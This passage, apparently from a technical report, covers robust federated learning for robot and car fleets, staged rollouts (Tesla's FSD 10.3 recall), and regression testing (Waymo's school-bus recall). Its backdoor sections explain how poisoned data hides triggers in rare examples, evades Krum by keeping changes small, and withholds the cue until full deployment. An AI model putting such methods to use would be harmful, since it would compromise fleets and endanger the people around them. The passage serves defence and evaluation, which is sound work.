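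Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured the same effect with a network that reads handwritten digits. They gave different workers different digits and made each successive digit rarer than the last. With no attackers, plain averaging reached an accuracy of 98.8%, but the median reached only 80.4%. The network trained with the median had learned only the two or three most common digits. Those digits also dominated the test images, so the overall accuracy understated how badly the network did on the rarer ones.

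They then used equal numbers of each digit and had five of the 25 workers copy one honest worker's changes. Accuracy was 92.7% with plain averaging and 64.3% with the median. A filter could not have identified the copies by their content, because they were identical to what an honest worker had sent. Clipping reached 98.8% in the first experiment and 91.5% in this one.

Karimireddy and colleagues also propose averaging the changes in small random groups, or buckets, before applying a robust rule, which makes a rare site less likely to stand out. With groups of two, the median's accuracy in the experiment without attackers rose from 80.4% to 95.6%. However, one bad sender corrupts its group's average, so pairing can double the share of bad inputs. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that grouping makes the inputs more alike only on average, and an attacker can do the most damage in rounds when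 it fails to make them more alike.

### A limit that no rule can beat

A better filter cannot remove this problem completely. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that if a fraction δ of senders are bad and honest senders differ by ζ², no method can guarantee an error below the order of δζ².

To state this exactly, let fᵢ(x) be the model's average error at site i when its parameters are x, and let f(x) be the average of fᵢ(x) over the honest sites. The gradient, ∇f(x), measures how the error changes as the parameters change, and it is zero at the model that suits the honest sites best. The theorem assumes that, for every x,

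average of ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇f(x)‖² over honest sites ≤ ζ²

For any training method, there is then a set of sites for which the final model has an expected squared gradient of at least

‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ δζ²/4

The theorem itself gives only the order, δζ², and the factor of a quarter comes from the proof. The honest sites' average error is also higher than it could be, by an amount of the order of δζ²/μ, where μ measures how sharply the error curves around its lowest point. (The published proof gives a factor of a quarter here too. The algebra seems to give an eighth, which doesn't affect the order.)

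Ten numbers can illustrate the proof. Nine sites send +1 and one sends −4. The right answer is 0.5 if all ten sites are honest, but 1 if the −4 comes from an attacker. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it has to give the same answer, and that answer will be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. With δ = 0.1 and ζ² = 2.5, the formula gives 0.0625, which is 0.25 squared.

The result holds even if the server has every site's complete error function and unlimited computing time. The server lacks only information about which sites are honest, so more recordings or longer training won't remove the limit. The limit applies to what can be guaranteed, and a particular fleet may do much better, for instance if its attackers are clumsy.

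There is an exception when one model can suit every honest site. The changes that honest sites send then all shrink towards zero as training goes on, so an attacker who keeps sending large changes will stand out. Karimireddy and colleagues show that training can then reach the best model if there are few enough bad senders. They argue that large networks usually have enough parameters for one model to suit every site. That seems less likely when two sites need different actions in situations that look the same to the robot, such as a fragile item in an ordinary box.

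### What happens with robots

Early work on robust reinforcement learning avoided the problem by assuming that all sites were alike. In *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021) had ten simulated agents learn a task together, three of them faulty or hostile. The tasks were balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and making a simulated robot run. The server finds the changes that are close to more than half of the others, picks the most central one, and discards every change too far from it. If changes from good agents differ from the true gradient by at most σ, a bad change that passes the filter can differ from it by at most 3σ.

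In the running task, when the three bad agents ignored the policy and acted at random, two standard methods failed to learn at all. With the filter, the group did about as well as ten healthy agents, and only slightly worse when the attackers knew exactly how the filter worked. The method provably tolerates any share of bad agents below half, but Fan and colleagues list as a limitation that every agent works in a copy of the same environment. With identical environments, ζ² is zero and the filter has no unusual site to remove.

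Tun, Thwal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Easy Clients*, trained eight simulated wheeled robots to reach a goal without a map. Four trained in an empty arena, two among randomly placed pillars and two in a fixed grid of pillars. After 60 rounds, the team tested the shared model in these three settings and two new ones.

With plain averaging, the robots succeeded in 68.7% of attempts. Half the weight in the average went to robots in the empty arena, which had little left to learn. The team simulated a fault in one of the two grid robots by replacing its actions with random ones. The average success rate fell to 55.0%, and success in the grid fell from 61.4% to 33.6%. The drop may have come partly from having one fewer healthy robot in the grid and partly from the broken robot's changes to the shared model.

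The team's alternative, FedDIA, gives more weight to robots whose training improves the shared model, especially in difficult places. Each robot tests the model before and after training on its own data. The server turns the results into an improvement score I and a difficulty score D, both scaled from 0 to 1 across the robots, and computes

weightᵢ ∝ exp(Iᵢ · (1 + Dᵢ))

FedDIA succeeded in 75.5% of attempts with eight healthy robots and 75.6% with the broken one. So it is possible, at least in simulation, to reduce a broken robot's influence without penalising sites for being unusual. A healthy robot in a hard place improved the model, but the broken robot didn't. The difficulty score's contribution is less clear, because in a smaller experiment the results varied too much between training runs to distinguish those with the score from those without it.

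FedDIA would probably not stop an attacker. The exponent ranges from 0 to 2, so in a fleet of eight, even a robot with the lowest possible score keeps about 2% of the weight, and it could still move the average any distance by sending a large enough change. The robots also report their own test results, so one that claimed an enormous improvement in a very hard place would push the other robots' improvement scores close to zero and could get about 51% of the weight. These are inferences from the formula. Tun and colleagues tested only the broken robot, and they did not compare FedDIA with the median or the trimmed mean.

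Healthy robots can produce different data even when they are the same model. Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning*, collected demonstrations of cube stacking with one type of low-cost arm at three sites. The recorded wrist rotations at two of the sites were 101.8 degrees apart on average and did not overlap, mainly because of differences in calibration and in how people operated the arms. With data like this, a filter based on distance could easily flag a healthy arm as broken.

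Duan and colleagues compared federated learning with training on pooled data, though they did not test such filters. In simulation, where all sites shared one virtual robot, a large vision-language-action model succeeded 97.5% of the time with plain federated averaging and 97.0% with pooled training. On the real arms, pooled training did much better, succeeding 70.8% of the time against 55.0% for federated training with two sites, and 67.8% against 43.3% with three. The federated model usually reached the right cube but often failed to grip or stack it accurately.

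### Backdoors in rare examples

The δζ² limit applies to average error. An attacker who plants a backdoor wants average error to stay low, so they have a reason to hide the backdoor among examples that few honest sites have.

*Attack of the Tails* tested this with image and text models. In one experiment, 200 simulated users trained an image classifier, ten at a time, and an attacker took part in every tenth round. The attacker labelled pictures of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The dataset contained other planes, but none in Southwest's colours. Across the tasks, such attacks could succeed when only 0.5% to 1% of users were hostile.

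Krum, one of the defences, keeps the single change closest to its neighbours and discards the rest. It blocked an attacker who could only alter training data, because training on the mislabelled planes produced an unusually large change. But an attacker who also controlled the local training could keep the change small enough to pass. Krum then made the attack stronger, because it sometimes accepted the attacker's change and discarded all the honest ones.

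The honest users had less success than the careful attacker in getting their changes selected. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues gave ten honest users some of the Southwest pictures, and Krum never selected a change from any of them. A less strict version, which keeps several changes, selected theirs only when more than one of these users took part in the same round. In another test, an honest user had 588 correctly labelled pictures of planes from WOW, another airline. Krum kept rejecting that user's changes, and the shared model classified those planes poorly.

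Discarding unusual users also weakens the defence itself, because it removes the data most likely to correct a backdoor hidden in unusual examples. When honest users held correctly labelled pictures of the same rare planes, their training partly erased the backdoor, though the attack was still fairly strong when they held half of the pictures. None of these tests used robots, although the robot backdoors described earlier also relied on cues that are absent from clean data.

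*FedStrategist* (2025) found similar trouble with Krum, which failed completely when five of 20 users were malicious and users' data differed strongly. No fixed rule was best in every setting. A newer idea is to judge a change by its effect on the model's predictions. *Poster: FedWM-Guard* (Liu, 2026) proposes running each car's contribution to a driving model through hidden test scenarios, then comparing the model's predictions with what cars later observe. The poster outlines an evaluation but has no results yet.

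### What a company can do with the recordings

A company that holds the recordings can use data attribution, which means looking for the examples that caused a bad behaviour, so it doesn't have to judge a site by one list of numbers.

*CUPID* (2025) does this for robots trained by imitation. The team runs the trained policy several times and scores each run. It then estimates how much each demonstration contributed to the good and bad runs:

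Ψ(ξ) = (1/m) Σᵢ (R(τᵢ)/H) Σ ψ((s′, a′), (s, a))

Here ξ is a demonstration, τᵢ is one of m test runs, R(τᵢ) is that run's score, and H is the number of steps in a run. The inner sum pairs every step of the run with every step of the demonstration. For each pair, ψ estimates how much training on action a in situation s made the policy more likely to take action a′ in situation s′. If a success scores +1 and a failure −1, a demonstration that mostly encouraged the actions in failed runs gets a negative total.

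A policy can do well on recordings and still control a robot badly, as Elluswamy said of driving networks. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis with a chapter on CUPID, gives this as the reason CUPID scores the policy's own runs rather than simply tracing prediction errors. The CUPID team uses the scores to decide which demonstrations to train on.

In the invented warehouse fleet, an engineer could use attribution to work backwards from a failure with a wedged box. If the demonstrations with the worst scores came mostly from the same ten robots, the engineer would know which machines to inspect. But this works only after someone has seen the failure, so a backdoor that nobody has triggered would stay hidden.

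The choice of test runs can also bring back the bias against unusual sites. If the company tests the gripper only on ordinary boxes, the fragile-goods site's gentle demonstrations may appear to cause failures, and deleting the lowest-scoring data would remove those demonstrations. The test runs need to include fragile goods.

Capping each site's share of the weight does less harm to unusual sites. The cap has to apply within each situation, because the ten faulty robots supplied only 1% of the fleet's data overall but 30 of the 40 examples of wedged boxes. Suppose all ten are at one site and the company limits any site to 25% of the weight in any situation. Each of the 30 examples would then count a ninth as much as one from elsewhere. A model that copies the action with the most weight would handle wedged boxes correctly, as long as the other ten examples agree.

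The cap does harm when the site is honest. If it is the only site with deep bins, its recordings may be the only ones that show how to free a wedged box, and the cap lets ten less relevant examples outweigh them. The 40 examples would also be worth only about 17 by the earlier formula for the effective number of examples. A cap keeps some of an unusual site's influence, whereas a trimmed mean can remove all of it. But a cap offers less protection against an attacker who needs only a few recordings, like the three that disabled the Lego-stacking arm.

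The company can also have a person review the outliers before removing any. In the ten-site example, the reviewer would check the two sites that sent −4. Watching 100 half-minute recordings from each would take less than two hours in total. The reviewer might see glassware at one site and ordinary boxes at the other. Removing only the second site would bring the average to 0.44.

The recordings alone may not show whether a site is genuine, though. The theorem holds even if the server knows each site's complete error function, so the server still couldn't tell a real fragile-goods site from an attacker whose fake data matched that of one. The company would need evidence that the attacker doesn't control, such as shipping records, footage from a fixed camera or a visit to the site.

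## Staged rollout and Tesla's withdrawn 2021 release

A company that can't filter out every bad recording can still limit the harm by releasing a retrained model to a few machines first. In October 2021, Tesla sent version 10.3 of FSD Beta, the test version of its Full Self-Driving software, to nearly 12,000 cars and withdrew it within a day. The fault did not come from training data, but the case is useful because a recall filing describes how Tesla noticed the problem and stopped the release.

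### The weekend of version 10.3

Tesla had already held the release back for a day. According to Carscoops, Musk said the release had caused a "regression in some left turns at traffic lights", which Tesla evidently found before its customers did.

The rest of the sequence comes from Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. Late on Saturday 23 October, Tesla sent the new software to cars in its early-access programme. On Sunday morning, owners began reporting false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking. Some owners' cars braked constantly even at a safe distance from the car ahead, according to The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update*.

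Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On affected cars, it switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored an earlier software version, or did both. By Sunday evening, its engineers had reproduced the fault and written a fix, which they tested overnight. Tesla began sending out version 10.3.1 on Monday morning, and on Tuesday it decided to issue a formal recall.

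The recall covered 11,728 cars. In the first version of the filing, dated 29 October, Tesla counted 11,704 and reported that all but 17 already had the correction. It had received 39 customer reports that were or might be related, and knew of no crashes or injuries.

Tesla attributed the fault to a broken connection between two chips in the car. It could occur when a car woke from Sentry Mode, which monitors the surroundings of a parked car, or from a standby mode in which one chip sleeps to save power. The neural networks on that chip then ran irregularly and could assign a negative speed to other vehicles. Presumably a car driving away could seem to be approaching, so the software sounded a warning or braked. Better training data would not have prevented the fault, but a badly trained network could cause the same symptoms, and Tesla could stop that network's release in much the same way.

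The early-access group had grown quickly. It had about 2,000 testers before version 10.0 in September, according to Not Tesla App's *How the 'Download FSD Beta' button will work*. Tesla does not mention a smaller first group for 10.3 in the filing, but one would probably have been enough to reveal the problem. The 39 reports amount to about one for every 300 cars. At that rate, the chance of at least one report would have been 96% with 1,000 cars, but only 28% with 100.

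Musk defended the release by saying that internal testing cannot cover every hardware configuration in all conditions (Insurance Journal, 2021). He was right, and a fault that depends on how a car wakes up is a good example. But the limits of internal testing are also a reason to start with fewer than 11,000 customers.

### From shadow mode to the whole fleet

A staged rollout can begin in shadow mode, in which the new model runs without controlling anything. This might have exposed the fault in 10.3, but only if the software ran on the same chips and woke from the same sleep state. It would then have issued brake commands when drivers saw no reason to brake. Like a test on stored recordings, shadow mode reveals less about errors that build up.

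The company's own staff usually come next. In 2023, Tesla gave version 12 to its engineering testers and then to other employees, the last step before customers, Electrek reported. A tracking service quoted by Teslarati put the employee group at more than 15,000 privately owned cars. If each car drove a hypothetical 30 miles a day with the system on, the group would cover 450,000 miles a day.

Tesla then releases the software to some customers and widens the group, sometimes quickly, if no serious problems appear. In *Tesla Starts Rolling Out FSD 12.5.1.5 to Customers With HW3 Vehicles*, Not Tesla App described a small first release and expected Tesla to extend it "tonight or tomorrow" if there were no major issues. Singh's *Tesla FSD V13.2.1 Is Going Wide* reports that version 13.2.1 went out in small waves and was due to reach most cars with newer hardware in the US and Canada within a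 couple of weeks.

Tesla followed a similar pattern in 2026. Quartz reported that Tesla employees had version 14.3 and that it might reach more drivers by the end of that week, starting with cars that had newer hardware. Version 15 was reaching early-access users in November (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*). The first customers outside the early-access group apparently all had recent Model Y cars in the US or Canada (Schock, 2026, *Tesla FSD v15 startet*). A wide release was due by the end of the year (Schock, 2026, *FSD 15 ist da*).

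These accounts rely largely on tracking sites and Musk's statements. They give the order of the groups but not how many problems would make Tesla stop a rollout.

Tesla executive Lars Moravy told the US Senate that two people must sign off each release with individual keys before a car can download it, according to Tesla North's *Tesla to Senate* (2026). This control makes it harder for an intruder or one rogue employee to send out software. It would not stop the release of a model with a hidden fault if both people believed the model was sound.

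Amazon's 2025 trial of the Robin sorting arms, by contrast, included a control group, which makes the result easier to interpret. If a holiday brings unusually awkward packages, both groups handle them, whereas comparing the new model with last month's results could make it look worse only because the packages were harder.

Finally, a staged rollout requires the ability to roll back, so the company needs a working copy of the old version and a fast way to install it. In a fleet learning loop, it should also set aside the recordings made while the bad version was running. Otherwise the next model could learn part of the fault from them. The company can identify these recordings only if each one includes the version number of the software that made it.

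### How long a trial has to last

The false braking in 10.3 happened often enough for owners to notice it overnight. Rarer harmful events take much longer to detect. Suppose one happens every million miles with the old software, and the first group to get the new version drives 20,000 miles a day. Even if the new version is just as safe, that group will have one event every 50 days on average.

If events happen independently, their number X follows a Poisson distribution:

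P(X = k) = e^(−μ) · μ^k / k!

Here μ is the expected number of events and k is the number that actually happen. k typically differs from μ by about √μ. After M million miles, μ is M if the new version is as safe as the old one and 2M if it is twice as dangerous.

Suppose the company wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. It needs a threshold c that a safe version rarely reaches and a dangerous one usually does. Treating the Poisson distribution as a bell curve gives two conditions:

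c = μ + 1.645√μ

c = 2μ − 0.842√(2μ)

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the distances from the centre of a bell curve, in standard deviations, that correspond to 5% and 80%. Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by √μ gives

√μ = 1.645 + 0.842√2 ≈ 2.84

so μ is about 8. The first group has to drive 8 million miles, which takes 400 days.

The bell curve slightly underestimates the mileage needed when counts are this small. An exact Poisson calculation gives 9.1 million miles, or 455 days, with an alarm at the 15th event. The company can stop as soon as that event happens, which would take 375 days on average if the rate had doubled.

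Detection time depends heavily on the size of the change. A tenfold increase would take only 15 days to detect, with an alarm at the second event, while a 50% increase would take nearly four years. These figures also assume that the company already knows the old rate precisely. If it had to measure that rate in a control group of the same size, each group would need about 18 million miles to detect a doubling.

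Amazon has a much easier problem. Robin missed 2.23% of picks in the control group of the 2025 trial, so about 360 picks would produce eight misses on average. At 6 million picks a day, the whole fleet makes 360 picks in about five seconds.

### Warning signs that come sooner

A car company can shorten the wait by counting events that are more common than collisions. The table applies the eight-event rule to Tesla's 2025 rates for assisted driving in North America, averaged over all road types. Hard braking means slowing by at least 3 metres per second each second.

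| Event | Rate per million miles | Miles needed to detect a doubling | Time at 20,000 miles a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major collision | 0.20 | 40 million | 5.5 years |
| Minor collision | 0.60 | 13 million | 660 days |
| Automatic emergency braking | 35 | 230,000 | 11 days |
| Hard braking | 1,740 | 4,600 | 6 hours |

The last two waits are probably too short, because these events are not independent. One aggressive driver or one snowy day can produce many events. Tesla's daily counts of automatic emergency braking varied 3 to 13 times as much as a Poisson distribution predicts, depending on the type of road. Some of that variation must have come from the growing number of miles driven during the year. But if the variance in a trial were ten times the Poisson value, the wait would be ten times as long, or about 110 days for emergency braking.

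The rates are in dispute. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) alleged "serious statistical problems" with Tesla's safety figures. But planning a trial requires only a rough estimate of the rates. If the true rate of emergency braking were twice as high, the wait would be half as long.

A more serious problem is that a warning sign may not rise and fall with the harm. Tesla argues that automatic emergency braking activations are a good substitute for collisions as a measure because the system activates only when a crash seems imminent. In release 10.3, it activated when there was no danger. That made the fault easy to notice, but it also shows that the number of activations can rise without an increase in real hazards.

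The count can also fall when the danger rises. In the invented example of balls rolling into the road, a rule that favoured smooth driving taught a network to slow down only a little. During a trial, that network would brake hard less often than the old one, and a company watching only for increases would mistake this for an improvement. The company would do better to investigate large changes in either direction and watch a sample of the recordings.

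Driver interventions are another frequent sign and can reveal when a car fails to brake. According to Tessie's *2026.27.11 release notes & statistics*, Tesla's software was asking drivers in September 2026 to choose a reason after taking over. Tesla claims that version 15 reduced critical interventions 25-fold, but Nedelea notes that the company did not disclose the baseline. Intervention counts also depend on drivers, who may take over less often as they come to trust the software, even if it has not improved.

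None of these signs would have revealed a behaviour that Tesla introduced on purpose. In October 2020, Tesla gave early-access cars a "rolling stop" function, which let them pass some stop signs without stopping completely. It decided to recall the function only in January 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA, according to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on the function. A car that rolls past a stop sign doesn't brake hard, and a driver who also rolls past stop signs has no reason to take over. A network could also learn the habit from human drivers, and a trial would reveal it only if someone had decided to count incomplete stops.

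### A first group unlike the rest of the fleet

Tesla chose its early FSD Beta customers for their careful driving. Musk said that owners with a perfect Safety Score, Tesla's rating of their driving, would get access first, followed by those with 99 and then 98, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Elon Musk shares FSD Beta rollout strategy, V10.2 release date*. Careful drivers are more likely to catch the software's mistakes, which protects the people around them but may also make the software look safer than it would be with an ordinary driver.

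The same applies to roads and hardware. If a new model makes collisions ten times as likely on ice and changes nothing elsewhere, its overall effect depends on how much the fleet drives on ice. Assuming the old collision rate was the same on every surface and 5% of the fleet's miles are on ice, releasing the model to everyone would raise the collision rate by 45%. But if the first group to get it lives mainly in California and drives only 0.1% of its miles on ice, its collision rate would rise by less than 1%, which no realistic trial could detect.

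Choosing the first group at random would help catch problems that arise in conditions common across the fleet, but it would help less with problems specific to a small site with unusual work. If a supplier tries a new model at 10 of its 200 warehouses, chosen at random, any particular warehouse has a 95% chance of being left out. The supplier could deliberately include the most unusual sites, or treat the first day at each new site as another trial.

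A reasonable compromise for cars is to release an update first to careful drivers, who can catch gross faults, and then to a random sample from every region and hardware type. The company would have to report results for each group separately, since a fault that affects only the older computer could go unnoticed in the average.

Supervision can also make the first group unrepresentative. A trial with customers tests the software and an attentive driver together, so it cannot establish how safe the software would be in a car with nobody ready to take over. Schock reports that Musk says version 15 also runs in Tesla's robotaxis.

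### A cue that never appears

A backdoor can go undetected even in a perfectly representative trial. If the cue that triggers it appears by chance once in 10 million miles on average, the probability of missing it in 8 million miles is e^(−0.8), or about 45%. A larger trial would reduce that probability. But an attacker who controls the cue, such as an object placed in view, can withhold it until the model is on every machine, so no number of ordinary trial miles would reveal the backdoor.

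Rollback might not help much either. It worked for 10.3 because the fault was new in that release. If poisoned recordings have been in the replay buffer for six months, several earlier versions may also contain the backdoor. The company would need a model from before the poisoning and a record of which data went into each version to identify it, and it would lose every improvement made since.

### Slower releases and delayed fixes

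A 400-day trial would be a poor choice for most updates because it delays any improvement. Suppose the fleet drives 10 million miles and has ten harmful events each day. If a new version would prevent a fifth of them, a 400-day delay would allow about 800 events that the new version could have prevented.

A small group also does less than one might expect to limit the harm from a modest rise in the event rate. Detecting a doubling takes about 8 million miles, and those miles bring about eight extra events whether the group drives them in 400 days or the whole fleet drives them in one day.

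Releasing to a small group first helps much more with severe faults, because a company needs time to notice a problem and stop the release. Suppose that takes a day and the new version makes harmful events 100 times as frequent. Releasing it to the whole fleet would cause about 990 extra events, while releasing it to a group that drives 20,000 miles in that day would cause about two.

This suggests starting with a small part of the fleet for a few days to catch severe faults, then widening quickly while continuing to count. A tenth of the fleet would drive the 8 million miles in eight days. Tesla usually widens a release within days or weeks, which therefore makes some sense, as long as someone keeps looking for rarer harm after the first night.

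Staging by hardware can cause much longer delays. When Tesla began sending version 12.5.1.5 to cars with its older computer in 2024, most of those cars were still running 12.3.6, according to Not a Tesla App. Some of the delay may have been unavoidable, because Tesla had to adapt the software to a slower computer. But it also meant that those owners got any safety improvements in the newer versions later.

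Stopping a release has drawbacks too. Some cars with 10.3 had no automatic emergency braking until they received the correction. Tesla did not say how many. If 5,000 cars each drove 30 miles without it, they would have missed about 28 activations at the 2025 rate for manually driven Teslas. Only some of those would have prevented a crash, but the loss of emergency braking was a good reason to release 10.3.1 after one night of testing.

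That decision was easier because the engineers knew the cause and could check that the correction removed it. A retrained model is harder to approve that quickly, because training it to fix one behaviour can change others. The company can return to the old version while testing the new one if the old version is safe enough. If it has the dangerous fault, it may be better to switch off the affected feature or keep the machines out of places where the fault matters until the new model is ready.

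## Regression testing and Waymo's school-bus recall

In November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to keep its robotaxis off the road while children were travelling to and from school. The cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses that had their lights flashing, which is illegal in every US state. Waymo refused and relied on a software fix instead. More violations followed, and a year later NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the fix had worked.

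### A fault that arrived with an update

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault first appeared in a software release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September. The cars were already programmed to move out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

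This was a regression caused by the interaction of two parts of the software. The feature for getting out of the way was old, but its inputs had changed. Testing only the predictions might not have exposed the problem, because the predictions could have become more accurate on average.

Waymo has not disclosed whether it retrained a model, rewrote code or did both, and the filing's field for the cause is blank. The fix stops the software from prioritizing getting out of the way over staying still for a bus. That sounds like a change to a decision rule, although training could have the same effect. The case is therefore not evidence that bad fleet data taught the cars to pass buses, but a developer that retrains a model faces the same difficulty in confirming that a fault is gone.

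There may also have been more than one fault. In the filing, Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin's bus cameras recorded 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, so at least seven of those are not among the 12. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025) counts six incidents since May, three months before the release. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the Austin district's transport, said that some cars had not stopped at all, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That is probably a different fault from stopping and then leaving too early.

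### Violations after the correction

NHTSA opened its first investigation on 17 October 2025 in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's engineers found the fault that month while analysing a rise in such incidents. Waymo began releasing a correction on 5 November and finished on 17 November.

Austin ISD complained in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that five violations had occurred after Waymo's reassuring letter of 5 November. But the last of the 19 recorded violations was on 14 November, when some cars may still have been running the old software, so those five don't establish that the correction had failed.

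Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles that it had already updated. Early that month, it tested two cars for four hours in a district car park with seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo described this as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions", according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The district recorded further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January.

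A remote assistant's wrong answer led to the January violation. The National Transportation Safety Board reports in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) that the car stopped correctly and sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped.

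Retraining the car's model might not have prevented that mistake, though a model that recognised the signals confidently would not have needed an assistant's answer. If a developer stored such answers as labels in a fleet learning loop, this one would also train the next model on data that wrongly marked the bus's signals as off. Waymo has not said whether it trains on its assistants' answers.

The violations became less frequent in Austin. The district had counted about 1.5 a week before the correction. By early March it had issued 25 tickets in total, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). That was six more in about 16 weeks, or about 0.4 a week, and slightly more if school holidays are excluded. If Waymo's cars met about as many buses as before, the drop is probably too large to be due to chance.

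Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, was still unimpressed. About 98% of the drivers ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning," he said. The comparison is a little unfair, because Waymo receives the tickets for a whole fleet. But a shared model should have an advantage, since one successful correction reaches every car.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported the correction complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is confidential. The query could lead to another recall, but it is not a finding that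 the correction failed. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March, though schools were closed for part of that time.

The incident rate could have fallen sharply after the correction even if most incidents happened then, because that period was much longer than the one before. If NHTSA had counted 100 incidents, with 40 in the two months before the correction and 60 in the nine school months after it, the rate would have fallen from 20 a month to fewer than seven.

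But the majority suggests that Austin's tickets don't cover every incident. If NHTSA counted all 19 of the earlier Austin violations, it must know of at least 20 later incidents, but Austin had issued only six more tickets by March. The others would have happened elsewhere or without a ticket.

### Stored scenarios, replay and simulation

Waymo wrote that it released the correction after "successful validation", but did not describe the tests in the filing. Developers usually run a regression suite on every new version, which is a collection of tests that each have a stored scenario and a condition for passing. One test might start with the car stopped ten metres from a school bus with flashing lights, and the car would pass if it stayed still until the bus's stop arm folded away.

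The cheapest way to run such a test is to replay a recorded drive. A program feeds the stored images to the new model and compares its actions with what the old model or a driver did. This works well as long as the new model's actions match the recorded ones. If the old model waited 20 seconds for a bus and the new model tries to leave after five, the developer can tell that the new model has failed without any further images.

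Replay becomes unreliable once the new model chooses a different action from the old one, because the remaining images show what happened after the old model's action. Suppose the recorded car wrongly drove past a bus, and the new model brakes. The next image still shows the bus getting closer, as if the brakes had no effect. The test can show that the new model starts to brake, but not whether the car would stay stopped, which was the failure in Waymo's August release.

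Small differences cause the same problem more slowly. If a car travelling at 15 metres per second steers half a degree to one side, it will be half a metre out of position after four seconds, while every recorded image still shows it in the middle of the lane. If the new model has a 2% chance each second of doing something materially different from the old one, about 55% of 30-second recordings will remain valid to the end.

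A simulator avoids this by computing a new scene after each action, but the developer has to decide how other road users behave. Waymo's fault depended on the software calculating that the car was in another vehicle's way, so a simulated road with one bus and no other traffic might never have triggered it. A better test suite would vary the number of lanes, the vehicles behind the car, and how impatient their drivers are.

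Trials with real machines include details that a simulator leaves out, but they are slow. If each trial in the Austin car park had taken five minutes, two cars could have completed 96 in four hours. Even with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Those trials would also have covered only seven buses in one car park.

### Negative flips

An overall score can hide regressions even when the suite contains the right scenarios. A negative flip is a scenario the old model handles correctly and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. In this invented example, a developer runs both models on the same 1,000 scenarios.

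| | New model succeeds | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model succeeds | 830 | 20 |
| Old model fails | 60 | 90 |

The score rises from 85% to 89%, because

change in score = (positive flips − negative flips) / scenarios = (60 − 20) / 1,000 = 4 points

The improvement is almost certainly real. If the new model were no better than the old one, each of the 80 flips would be equally likely to go either way, and a split as uneven as 60 to 20 would be extremely rare. But 20 of the flips are regressions, and the score would have risen by the same 4 points with 40 positive flips and no regressions.

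Whether the developer should release the new model depends on which scenarios flipped. If the 20 are scattered among awkward parking manoeuvres, releasing it may be sensible. If 20 of the suite's 25 school-bus scenarios flipped, the model fails 80% of them, and the developer should not release it, whatever its average score. Customers may also mind a new failure more than an old one, because they have learned where they can rely on the machine.

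Some flips are noise, because many robot policies involve randomness and a physical scene is never set up exactly the same way twice. Suppose both models succeed 90% of the time on each of 100 difficult scenarios. The chance that the old model succeeds and the new one fails is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, so the developer should expect nine negative flips from those scenarios even if the new model is no worse. The developer can get a baseline by running the old model twice and counting the flips between the two runs. Repeating each scenario that flipped between the old and new models ten or twenty times can then identify the real regressions.

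### Stopping a comparison early

Trials are easy to repeat in simulation, but on a real robot each one may need a person to reset the scene. Running a few trials, looking at the result and continuing only if it is unclear can save effort, but it makes an ordinary statistical test more likely to give a false alarm. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm when checked once has about a 19% chance if someone checks it ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first positive result.

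Sequential tests allow for repeated checking. A simple one runs both models from the same starting scene each time and keeps a running number, E, which starts at 1:

E ← 1.5 · E if only the new model succeeds

E ← 0.5 · E if only the old model succeeds

E stays the same if both models succeed or both fail. If E reaches 20, the developer concludes that the new model is better. If the models are equally good, E is as likely to rise as to fall, so its expected value stays at 1. The chance that E ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, however often the developer checks.

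Eight positive flips with no negative ones are enough, because 1.5⁸ is about 26. With three positive flips for every negative one, as in the example, the test would need about 24 flips on average. Since 8% of the scenarios flip, that is about 300 scenarios instead of 1,000.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a more efficient test for comparing robot policies. Its stopping rule is tailored to a small budget of trials, such as 50. In simulated and real comparisons, the test needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier methods with the same limit on false alarms.

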